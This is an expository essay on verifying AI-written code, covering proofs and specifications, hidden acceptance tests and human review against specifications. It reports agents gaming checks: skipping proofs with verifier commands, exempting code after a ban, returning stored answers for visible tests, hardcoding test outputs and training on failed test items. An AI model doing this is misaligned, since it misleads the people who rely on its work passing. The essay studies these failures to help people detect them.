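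One example from the owner could expose the misreading. A guest due at 9 p.m. on Friday who cancels at 6 p.m. on Wednesday should get a refund, because the cancellation comes 51 hours before arrival. The guest gets no refund under the specification, which counts the 45 hours to 3 p.m. instead. But the owner has to think of a guest due after 3 p.m., because an example with a guest due at 3 p.m. fits both readings.

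## Proving code correct and reading what was proved

Once the hotel owner has corrected the arrival time and approved the specification, a verifier can check the agent's code against it without anyone reading the code. Somebody still has to read what the verifier proved, and knowing roughly how a verifier works makes that easier.

### Working backwards through a loop

The Dafny program below adds up the first n odd numbers. For n = 3 it computes 1 + 3 + 5, which is 9. The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification, which is that the result must be n² for any non-negative n.

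```
method SumOdds(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * n
{
  var k := 0;
  total := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant k <= n
    invariant total == k * k
  {
    total := total + 2 * k + 1;
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The verifier starts from the postcondition and works back towards the precondition, calculating what must be true before each line. If total must equal k² after the line `k := k + 1`, then total must equal (k + 1)² before it, because that line replaces k with k + 1. The line before that adds 2k + 1 to total, so before it runs, total + 2k + 1 must equal (k + 1)².

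This doesn't work for the loop as a whole, because the number of passes depends on n. The invariants reduce the loop to three conditions that don't mention the number of passes:

1. On entry: if n ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ n and 0 = 0².
2. On each pass: if k < n and total = k², then k + 1 ≤ n and total + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)².
3. On exit: if k ≥ n, k ≤ n and total = k², then total = n².

A solver then looks for whole numbers that break one of these conditions. There are none, since the second condition only expands (k + 1)², and in the third k has to equal n. This proves the postcondition. Dafny also checks that the loop ends, which is true because n − k falls by 1 on each pass.

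If the two lines inside the loop were swapped, the program would compute 3 + 5 + 7 instead. The second condition would then require total + 2k + 3 = (k + 1)², which fails when k and total are both 0, and the verifier can report those values as a counterexample. A proof can also fail when the program is correct. Without the invariant `k <= n`, the verifier would reject the original program because it couldn't rule out k = 5 and n = 3 when the loop ends.

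An AI can write the invariants unsupervised, because a wrong one makes a verification condition fail and can't get a faulty program accepted. A reader who trusts the verifier can skip the code and its invariants and read only the specification.

### How much AI can prove

Success rates depend heavily on what the AI is given. The 2024 benchmark DafnyBench supplies 782 programs with their specifications, and the AI has to add only the missing invariants and similar hints. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) also tests its system on 250 competition problems for which the system has to write the program as well. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses 43 whole repositories, translated into Lean from real projects, rather than single programs. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 reported issues from real Python projects to compare agents that received a correct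 formal specification with agents that had to write one.

| Task | The AI receives | The AI writes | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Program and specification | Proof hints | 725 of 782 (92.7%) |
| Competition problems | Specification | Program and proof | 56.4% of 250 |
| *Vero*, proofs only | Programs and specifications | Proofs | 25 of 43 repositories |
| *Vero*, code and proofs | Specifications | Programs and proofs | 27 of 43 repositories |
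| *SWE-Proof*, specification supplied | Issue and specification | Fix and proof | 95% of 500 |
| *SWE-Proof*, specification not supplied | Issue | Specification, fix and proof | 85% of 500 |

The best result on DafnyBench was 68% when the benchmark came out. AxDafny reached 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro by returning the verifier's error messages to the model and letting it try again, up to 20 times. The same model scored 68.5% in a single attempt, and most of the improvement came within the first five attempts. An agent might also pass by weakening the specification, so AxDafny checks that every original precondition and postcondition is still there and rejects commands that make Dafny accept something without proof.

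A verified program can still be too slow or use too much memory to be usable. On the easy and medium competition problems, AxDafny produced 127 verified programs, but only 38 passed the original contest tests. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. Translating Dafny into Python accounts for some of the slowness, but the specifications also had no requirements for speed. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a repository's algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that was easier to prove correct and that the specification allowed.

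In *Vero*, the best agent, GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the specifications but proved every specification in only 27 repositories. The repositories average 63 specifications each, so even fewer would have been complete if the failures had been spread evenly. The failures were concentrated in repositories where many proofs depended on the same few invariants, which the agent hadn't found. Ye and colleagues count only complete repositories as successes because the code may violate an unproved specification.

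Newer results suggest that proving code correct is quickly getting easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs took 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 1.5 million per library. Nobody will read those lines, or needs to if the checker is sound. But a library can have these security properties and still not do what it was meant to do.

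*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) presents a prover that scores close to the maximum on established benchmarks but proved only 1,054 of 2,000 statements about competition programs. An automated pipeline generated the statements, so some may be false and therefore unprovable.

### Who writes the specification

The *SWE-Proof* results are the most relevant to intent. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85% of the issues without a formal specification. Having it write a specification and prove its fix correct made no real difference, but giving it a correct specification from the researchers raised the rate to about 95%. Ma and colleagues had other models audit the specifications Claude wrote, and 56% passed. Those that failed usually described some of the functions involved correctly but left out others.

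A real project could probably expect less than 95%, because Ma and colleagues' pipeline wrote its specifications with access to the correct fix and the tests used for grading, which no one has when work starts. A specification also shows which functions need changing, and that information alone raised the rate to 88%. The remaining gain still suggests that an agent can make good use of a correct specification and that getting one is the harder problem.

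Training can make weak specifications more damaging. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, rewarded models whenever Dafny accepted their programs. Their average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum, partly because they learned to satisfy loose specifications without solving the problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let models revise their answers, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two experiments used different tasks, so the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the earlier reward came from exploiting loose specifications.

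### Accepted, connected and correct

Vendors and researchers often report the share of programs that a verifier accepted. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that this figure combines three questions, and illustrate them with a program that should return the largest number in a list:

| Question | How the program can fail |
|---|---|
| Did the verifier accept it? | The program returns the first number, and the verifier rejects it |
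| Does the proof refer to the specification? | The file defines what a correct maximum is, but the program's postcondition never uses that definition |
| Does the specification match the requirement? | The definition asks only for a result of at least 0, so the program can return 0 for [5, 3, 7] |

Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a 2025 pipeline that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they ran it ten times on each of the 164 short programming tasks in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification.

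These figures partly reflect the prompt, whose worked example has no postcondition. It lists expected outputs instead, which Dafny checks only when the program runs, and the model copied that pattern. Dafny still proved some properties of these programs, such as termination. About 93% of all the programs passed HumanEval's basic tests, so most of the code was probably fine, but the "99.1% verified" figure added almost no evidence of that.

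A missing reference also doesn't show that a postcondition is empty. The postcondition `result == 2 * x`, for example, is meaningful without referring to a definition elsewhere. Conversely, a postcondition can refer to a definition that is always true and still be empty. The check takes under a hundredth of a second and helps find proofs that deserve a closer look, but it can't determine whether they are any good.

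Vempaty and colleagues' pipeline rejects any program whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% (124 of 1,080) and 14.8% (229 of 1,545) of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests. Possible causes include a weak specification, a faulty translation from Dafny to Rust, and a mistake in the tests. On the second set, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the tests, but only 535 of them also passed the benchmark's checks on their preconditions and postconditions, so working code often came with a specification that would also have accepted broken code.

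### What the proof takes for granted

Even a perfect specification of the software is only part of what the owner wants. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three things: the requirement R, which is a condition on the world; the specification S, which covers only what the machine can sense and control; and the assumptions E about how the rest of the world behaves. Jackson and Zave, another software researcher, hold that the three should satisfy

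`E, S ⊢ R`

R must follow logically from E and S together. A verifier that checks code against S doesn't show that E is true or that R follows from E and S.

Jackson's example is a lift. The requirement is that the car stop at the floor a passenger asked for. The software can't stop the car directly, but it can switch off the motor when a sensor comes on. In Jackson's figures, the sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If worn brakes let it travel 12 inches, it stops nearly 4 inches too high, and passengers may trip. The software has still met its specification, and a proof that it does so is still valid.

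At the hotel, the requirement is that guests who cancel in time get their money back. The software can only send a refund instruction to a payment company. The assumptions are that the company carries out the instruction, the guest's card account is still open and the computer's clock is right. Writing these assumptions down prompts the owner to ask what happens when the account is closed. The owner might then add to the specification that the software should alert the front desk.

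Assumptions about people are especially easy to get wrong. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) describes a door that opens when somebody enters a valid password. This keeps strangers out only if people keep their passwords to themselves. They might in an office, but in a care home where residents can't remember their passwords and share them, the same software fails to keep strangers out even though it is correct.

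The assumptions must also be consistent with one another and with the specification. Anything follows from a contradiction, including the requirement, so a proof that relies on contradictory assumptions is worthless even though every step is valid.

### Faults found in verified software

Studies of verified systems have mostly found faults in the assumptions and specifications rather than in the proved code. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16, of which 11 were in the thin layer of code that connected the verified part to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications.

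The researchers looked specifically for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. But two servers relied on false assumptions about their environment, which Jackson calls E. One crashed when part of a client's request arrived before the rest, because its developers had assumed that a single read would return the whole request. The other relied on every message arriving exactly once, but used a network protocol that can lose or duplicate messages.

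The sample is small and the systems were research prototypes, but *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports the same pattern in CompCert, a much more mature system. All the known problems in this verified C compiler were in its specification or in unverified code.

AI-written software has produced similar cases. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post on kirancodes.me, describes an attack on lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib that AI agents wrote and verified. A Claude agent that had not been told the code was verified ran it on 105 million generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find that a 156-byte file with a stated content size of several exabytes could crash the program. The fault was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. The agent also found a memory error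 in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

In another case the gap was in the specification. For *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a language with a built-in verifier, which proved all 49,280 conditions it generated. Philipp estimates that one module took six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks of work for a junior developer, though this is a single rough comparison.

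One program nevertheless calculated its encryption keys from the right inputs in the wrong order. Its opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used independent program, appeared to work, but the two could not exchange the first encrypted message. No condition covered the order of the inputs. For this program, as for most of the collection, the proofs established only that it would not fail with errors such as reading outside an array. A reader who saw "49,280 conditions proved" could easily have assumed that the proofs covered more than that.

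Philipp also caught an agent using a command that makes the verifier accept a statement without proof. After Philipp banned this, the agent started marking sections of code as exempt from verification. Some exemptions are legitimate, such as those for code that communicates over a network, so a person has to judge each one.

The verifier can also be wrong. In July 2026 the developers of Lean fixed a bug in the kernel, the small program that every Lean proof depends on. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to get any statement accepted, even a false one. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account of an AI-assisted proof that used the bug to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had recently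 had a different one, and a single false proof could exploit both. Using two checkers therefore makes an error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Kernel bugs seem to be much rarer than missing requirements. But the risk grows if AI systems search hard for anything a checker will accept, because they may find bugs that a person writing an honest proof would never run into.

### Guaranteed safe AI

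*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposed extending this approach from software to AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The world model corresponds to Jackson's E, the safety specification to R, and a description of the AI's behaviour to S.

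The difficulty is the size of E. For the lift, a few measurements are enough, and an engineer can repeat them every year. For an AI that runs a hotel, E would have to describe how guests, staff and suppliers respond to the AI's actions. Easterbrook's care home shows how one ordinary habit can break a simple assumption. The safety specification may also refer to things the system can't observe. Jackson mentions a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. A better proof wouldn't let ordinary lift software do this, because the lift can't tell passengers apart.

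Defenders of the proposal reply that they aren't promising certainty about the world. A world model can use ranges or probabilities where exact predictions are impossible, so the proof gives an upper limit on the chance of harm. Developers can start with narrow tasks that people already know how to model, and a monitor can switch to a simpler, safer system when observations stop matching the model. Defenders can also point out that every argument for an AI system's safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that critics can at least examine the ones that are written down.

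This reply seems strong for problems like the lift, where a monitor could detect that the car is stopping a little too high long before anyone gets hurt. It is weaker where the first sign of a wrong model would be the harm itself. A proved limit on the probability of harm also depends on the model, so if the model is wrong, the real probability can be much higher than the limit. The proposal would still make it clearer what people have to check, which is valuable even if they can't check all of it.

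### What to read in a certificate

A certificate is whatever a developer offers as evidence that code is verified, usually the specification, the code and a proof that a verifier accepted. The invariants and proof steps are the longest part, and a reader can skip them. These are the parts worth reading:

1. The statement that the verifier accepted. It may not be the one in the announcement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), in a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, discusses 290 mathematical results from OpenAI that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.
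2. Every definition that the statement uses. A condition called `RefundIsCorrect` guarantees only what its definition requires.
3. The precondition. If it excludes real bookings, the proof doesn't apply to them.
4. Anything the verifier accepted without proof. In Dafny, this includes `assume` and `{:axiom}`. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists what a theorem depends on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a false proof that Lean appeared to accept, and the list revealed an extra assumption that Lean's compiler was correct.
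5. The boundary of the verified code. The reader needs to know which files the proof leaves out, and whether the program that runs is the one that the verifier checked. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a report on AI agents that built verified checkers, warns that the boundary includes the output, since a checker can reach the right verdict and print the wrong one.
6. The name and version of the verifier, and whether anyone has checked the proof again with an independent one.
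7. What the statement doesn't mention. Speed, memory use and privacy are common omissions, as is any requirement from the original request that has no matching condition.
8. The assumptions about the world outside the software, with the name of whoever checks each one and what happens if it turns out to be false. For the hotel, the entry for "the guest's card account is still open" might name the front desk, which arranges a bank transfer when a refund bounces.

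## Acceptance tests that the agent cannot see

Few programs are proved correct, so people accept most software because it passes tests. A coding agent can usually see those tests. It runs them, reads the failures and changes the code until everything passes. This generally makes the software better. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), two models succeeded 4 to 5 percentage points more often when they could see the tests from a project's earlier requests.

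However, passing a test is weaker evidence that a program works if the agent wrote the program to pass that test. Suppose the hotel owner supplies two tests. In one, a guest cancels a single room and gets a full refund. In the other, a guest books two rooms and gets a discount. An agent can pass both without working out the refund for a guest who cancels one of two discounted rooms. If the owner withholds a test of that case and the program passes it, the owner has some evidence that the agent solved the whole problem. *Held-out tests* like this are hidden from the agent while it works and used only to judge the result.

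### One feature at a time

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much difference hiding the tests makes. Their 30 tasks range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, which takes about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each of a single feature. An average of 93 held-out tests combine the features. In the database task, separate visible tests check that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test can require all three in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets. The paper's main measure is

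`gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed`

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests were often much lower. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 points lower on them than on the visible tests, depending on how the researchers organised its attempts.

The worst gaps were in large projects. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But code size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor guide to any one project. Some tasks also have few held-out tests. The SQL database has only 11, so each is worth about nine points.

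Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. The models in the study are now several releases old, so today's gaps are probably smaller.

Giving agents more attempts didn't remove the gap, and the largest gaps often grew. In two of the three search methods, the agent next revises the version with the best visible score. On the C compiler task, one such search produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search then replaced it with a program that recognised the visible tests and returned stored answers. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

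Anyone deciding whether to accept software should look at the held-out score, because a small gap doesn't by itself show quality. A program that fails every test has a gap of 0, while the real compiler had a gap of 10 points.

### Gaming or failing to integrate

Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of *reward hacking*, in which an agent raises its test score without doing what the person wanted. They reason that a genuine solution would pass both sets of tests, so any gap reflects reward hacking. But ordinary bugs can also cause a gap, because a test that combines features gives the program more chances to fail. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time and its failures are independent. It passes 95% of the tests that use one feature, but only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the tests that use four, which is a gap of 14 points without any reward hacking. If the agent then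 fixes the visible failures, the visible score rises to 100%, and the gap may widen even though the program has improved.

The paper's evidence supports this explanation. The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't share information. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The researchers accept that the agent wasn't deliberately gaming the tests.

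The researchers also added tests of feature combinations to the visible set. The average gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that agents could combine the features once a test prompted them to. But on the C compiler task the gap rose by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed, probably because the combinations were hard to get right.

A gap can also appear in software that nobody developed against the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a different C compiler under human supervision, working towards a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs. It passed 98% of *SpecBench*'s visible compiler tests and 83% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected but accepted. The collection had contained only valid programs. The 83% may overstate the compiler's performance, because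 half of the 299 held-out tests came from that same collection. Without them, its pass rate would have been about two-thirds.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten newer agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, extend a software feature over several stages. The agents saw neither the acceptance tests nor their results, which left little opportunity to game them. They passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but the whole feature worked only 28.5% of the time. Some decline is inevitable, since the whole feature needs every stage to work. But 73% of failed later stages contained errors inherited from earlier ones, and after about 95% of failed stages, the agents never noticed the error.

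Most of the gap therefore looks like ordinary failure to make the parts work together rather than gaming. A guest gets the wrong refund in either case, but the remedies differ. Hiding the tests makes gaming harder but doesn't help an agent that can't fit the parts together. That agent may need smaller tasks or visible tests of combinations.

### Tests that reject right answers

Gaming does happen, and badly written tests can encourage it. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems along with tests that the agents could read and edit. For nine of the problems, which the researchers call ambiguous, the tests accepted only one of several right answers or contradicted the problem statement. As specifications, these tests are unsound. The table counts the problems for which each agent wrote answers to particular tests into its program:

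| Agent | Of 9 ambiguous problems | Of 145 other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2 | 0 |

Nine problems are a small sample, and for some of them a program written without cheating had almost no chance of passing. The same thing would happen if the hotel owner asked for any unique booking number but the test accepted only 1047. The right response is to correct the test, so the agent needs a way to report the problem. *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), by a member of StrongDM's AI team, recommends letting agents finish without changing any code if they explain why, and warns that they will otherwise invent work.

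Newer figures suggest that some models game tests less than their predecessors, but that the rate depends heavily on the task. Gabor and colleagues also tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They found no significant trend over time across all developers, although rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that models may now be gaming harder problems instead.

*Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's own evaluations, reports that Claude Mythos Preview gamed the tests at a rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for Claude Opus 4.6. An instruction not to game the tests lowered the rate to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), no agent gamed a task based on a mathematics contest, but an automated check flagged most runs on another task.

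Held-out tests don't catch everything. Gabor and colleagues kept back up to ten tests per problem. On the unambiguous problems, no program with stored answers passed both the visible and the held-out tests, but three of Claude Code's programs passed both with shortcuts that don't work in general. The researchers had chosen the held-out tests at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so both sets left the same cases untested. *SpecBench*'s held-out tests are more informative because they are designed to check something different from the visible ones.

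### Optimising an incomplete objective

Tests always leave something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions, an agent that optimises an incomplete objective eventually makes things worse than if it had done nothing. In their model, the world is in a state s with several attributes that a person values. The person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute, but a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits how much of everything is possible at once. The agent maximises a *proxy*, a score that rises with only some of the attributes. The main theorem concerns the set

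`{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}`

Suppose that for every utility level u, the set of all possible states that give the person utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, this requires that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, fully optimising any incomplete proxy pushes utility below any given level, provided that an attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, an agent can optimise at least one incomplete proxy forever and keep returning to utility of at least u.

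As a small example, suppose the hotel's tests reward a faster booking page but don't measure how well it protects guests' data. Let x be speed, starting from 0, and y be protection, both in arbitrary units. The owner values them equally, so U = x + y. The first gains in speed cost little, but each further gain requires removing more security checks:

`y ≤ 10 − x²/10`

| Speed x | Best possible protection y | Owner's utility |
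|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 30 | −80 | −50 |

The tests show an improvement in every row. The owner is best off at x = 5, and beyond x = 10 the owner is worse off than at the start. An agent that fully optimises speed will stop only when protection can't fall further. If the lowest possible value of y is −80, the owner ends up with −50. If it is 0, the agent stops at x = 10 and the owner has lost nothing overall. This is why the theorem requires that the missing attribute can fall far enough.

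The theorem's proxy always rewards further increases in the attributes it covers, but a test suite's score cannot exceed 100%. An agent that stops when all tests pass may stop before it does much damage. The theorem therefore applies more directly to open-ended scores such as speed or cost.

Zhao and colleagues' appendix includes an earlier study that used a similar score. Agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors, and the researchers checked whether the changes also sped up the training of a whole AI model. After 10 rounds of revision, the share of tasks with a gain in program speed was 26 percentage points higher than the share with a gain in training speed. After 100 rounds, the difference was 58 points. This fits the idea that real gains come early and later ones are increasingly empty, though an empty gain isn't necessarily harmful.

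An omitted attribute can also be poor even when the agent hasn't traded it for another. Compagna (2026), writing for a security vendor, reports that Claude Fable 5 passed the functional tests on 59.8% of 200 tasks but the security tests on only 19%. A buyer who ran only the functional tests could miss many security failures, though the result doesn't show that the model sacrificed security to make the code work.

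Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. In one, the agent leaves every attribute missing from the proxy unchanged, so any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. At the hotel, the agent would make the page faster without weakening its security. This is difficult because the agent has to protect things nobody listed.

The other remedy is for the owner to check regularly and either change the proxy or stop the agent. An owner who stops the agent at x = 5 keeps the full 12.5. The guarantee requires the agent to give up protection only where this gains speed, and to change things no faster than the owner can react. An agent that does a week's work overnight could easily break the second condition.

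### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM's AI team relies heavily on hidden tests. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out the team's rules that humans must neither write nor review code. According to StrongDM, people still define what the system should do, the scenarios it must handle and the constraints that matter. By itself, the ban on review can at most stop a team from relying on a quick look at the code to make up for a missing test.

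StrongDM's team began with ordinary tests, but agents soon took shortcuts such as returning `true` whatever the input. The team now uses *scenarios*, which each describe a user's task from start to finish. For the hotel, a scenario might have a guest book two rooms, cancel one the next day and check the refund. The team often stores scenarios outside the codebase, which protects against agents rewriting them or fitting the code to them. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) compares this to aggressive testing by an outside team.

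A language model judges the results, partly because much of StrongDM's software uses AI itself and can behave acceptably in more than one way. The team calls its measure *satisfaction*:

`satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user / all runs observed`

This protects against tests that reject right answers, and it can reveal software that works only some of the time. But an average can hide a serious fault. If the hotel runs 100 scenarios ten times each, 99% satisfaction could mean that ten scenarios each failed once, or that one scenario failed all ten times because guests arriving after 3 p.m. never get their refunds.

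Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the judge may share the builder's blind spots. If both counted the 48 hours back from 3 p.m., the judge would accept the missing refunds as correct. The article adds that no industry standard defines what satisfaction score is high enough.

StrongDM also builds clones of the outside services its software depends on, including Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* explains that the team builds each clone from the service's interface and known edge cases, then compares it with the real service until they stop finding differences. Agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the clones and test failures that would be dangerous to cause on a live service. The hotel could use a clone of its payment company to check what happens when the connection fails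 halfway through a refund. But the clone may differ from the real service in a way nobody has noticed. If the clone accepts refunds to closed accounts and the real service rejects them, every scenario will pass but some guests won't get their refunds.

StrongDM has described its methods in detail, but its accounts include no results, such as defect rates, satisfaction scores or comparisons of the judge's verdicts with those of real users. Nor does StrongDM say there how many of the scenarios people write. McCarthy refers to "synthetic" scenarios, which suggests that models write at least some. That could be a weakness. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote tests for 165 applications from specifications alone. On average, 88% of their tests were valid, but even the best agent's tests detected only 55% of the faulty versions of the applications.

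### When hidden results reach the agent

Hidden scenarios still influence the work through their results. StrongDM's *The Principles* describes a loop that runs until the held-out scenarios pass and keep passing. This is a good way to find and fix bugs, but the final pass is no longer independent evidence, because the loop would have continued if the scenarios had failed.

Even telling the agent only whether it passed or failed has this effect. Suppose each faulty program has a 5% chance of passing the hidden tests by luck. If the agent submits up to 20 different faulty programs and stops at the first pass, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An agent that learns from each failure can do better than luck, either by fixing the fault or by working around the tests.

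Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, observed what agents do with this information. They asked two agents to rebuild a web table as a reusable library for a different programming framework, using a working original as the specification. The 222 hidden tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In some runs, the agents could request results, which showed only each test's name and whether it passed.

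In the six runs without this feedback, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. In the 11 runs where agents used the feedback, they passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those 11, the demonstration page did at least part of the library's job, and that part of the library was unused or missing. One of the seven produced no library at all. The other four runs delivered libraries that the page did use, and they also scored 222, so the two groups couldn't be distinguished by score.

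This was a single task with 18 runs. The researchers distinguish the behaviour from gaming because the tests were fair and the page really did what they checked. The agents had built what the tests measured instead of what they were asked to build. Telling them to treat the tests as an aid rather than the goal seemed to help Claude, but both GPT runs that used the tests under that instruction still bypassed the library.

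Agents can also use feedback more directly. *Open-Endedness Bench* reports 24 cases of gaming by two models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In 22 of them, the agent wrote training data from test items. It ran the evaluation, read which items had failed, wrote training examples to cover them and ran the evaluation again.

A team can still use feedback if it divides its scenarios into two sets. The working set guides the agent, as StrongDM's scenarios do. The team runs the final set only after the agent has finished. When a final scenario fails, the team moves it to the working set to guide the fix and writes a new one for the next final check.

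The final set doesn't have to be huge, since passing 60 randomly chosen scenarios is fairly good evidence of a failure rate below 5%. But every round of fixes needs new scenarios, because otherwise the agent is again working towards results it has already received. The hotel could take these scenarios from its records of real cancellations, though someone who knows what the owner wants would have to decide what refund each guest should have received.

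## Human review against a specification, and who answers for the result

Hidden scenarios reveal a wrong refund only if one of them triggers it. Someone who reads the code can notice faults that no scenario covers, and an approved specification should help by giving them something to compare the code with. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* reports an experiment by Garg (2026) that tested this idea.

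### Reviewing with and without the rules

In Garg's study, AI models wrote two versions of a small banking service. The specification ended with 20 named rules, one of which was that repeating a transfer request must not move the money twice. Garg counted 11 departures from the rules in one version and 10 in the other. The count was based on inspection of the source code rather than on tests, because a test suite had missed real defects that reviewers found.

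Five reviewers with three to ten years' experience each reviewed two versions of the code. They had the specification and design documents for one version, and only a description of the operations it offered for the other. They couldn't run the code or use AI. Three AI models then did 90 reviews under the same two conditions.

| | People with the specification | People without it | Models with the specification | Models without it |
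|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real faults found (recall) | 0.525 | 0.518 | 0.376 | 0.377 |
| Share of findings tied to a named rule (attribution) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Minutes per review | 48 | 27 | – | – |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 | – | – |

The specification made no visible difference to how many faults people or models found. Five people are too few to rule out a moderate improvement, and the use of a banking example may have hidden one. An experienced programmer already knows that a transfer shouldn't create money, so reviewers without the specification could supply many of the rules themselves. They couldn't supply the hotel's refund deadline, because a reviewer who sees the number 24 can't tell from it that the owner wanted 48. Even in the banking study, reviewers without the specification repeatedly said that they "could not tell whether the behavior was intended".

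The difference in attribution was almost inevitable, since nobody can cite a rule they haven't seen. The more informative result is that reviewers who had the rules could tie about four in five of their findings to a rule.

Garg reports p = 0.043 for the differences in attribution and time, but this rests on an approximation that works badly for such small samples. If the specification made no difference, each reviewer would be equally likely to score higher with it or without it, which gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns for five reviewers. The most extreme result is that all five differ in the same direction. There are two such patterns, so the smallest value that an exact two-sided signed-rank test can give is

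`2 / 32 = 0.0625`

With five reviewers, no result could have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Garg calls the study a small pilot and treats the result as evidence of an effect's consistent direction, not its size.

If the only aim is to find faults, a second reviewer may be a better use of the time. Two people reviewing without a specification would take about 53 minutes between them. If they missed faults independently, together they would find 1 − (1 − 0.518)², or 77%, of the faults. Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult faults, so the true figure would be lower.

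Attribution is still useful, because a finding tied to a rule is easier to act on. A developer who learns that the code breaks the 48-hour rule knows what to fix, but if the finding is only "this deadline looks odd", someone has to go back to the owner. Rules also stop reviewers from redesigning the software. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) describes a project that used AI to write Python libraries that need no other libraries. Reviewers who saw only the changed code suggested new behaviour, and applying their suggestions made the libraries 5.5 percentage points less compatible with the originals. When reviewers could raise only code-quality problems and departures from a frozen specification, findings fell from 19–34 per module to four or five, and compatibility no longer fell.

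### Writing the specification before the code
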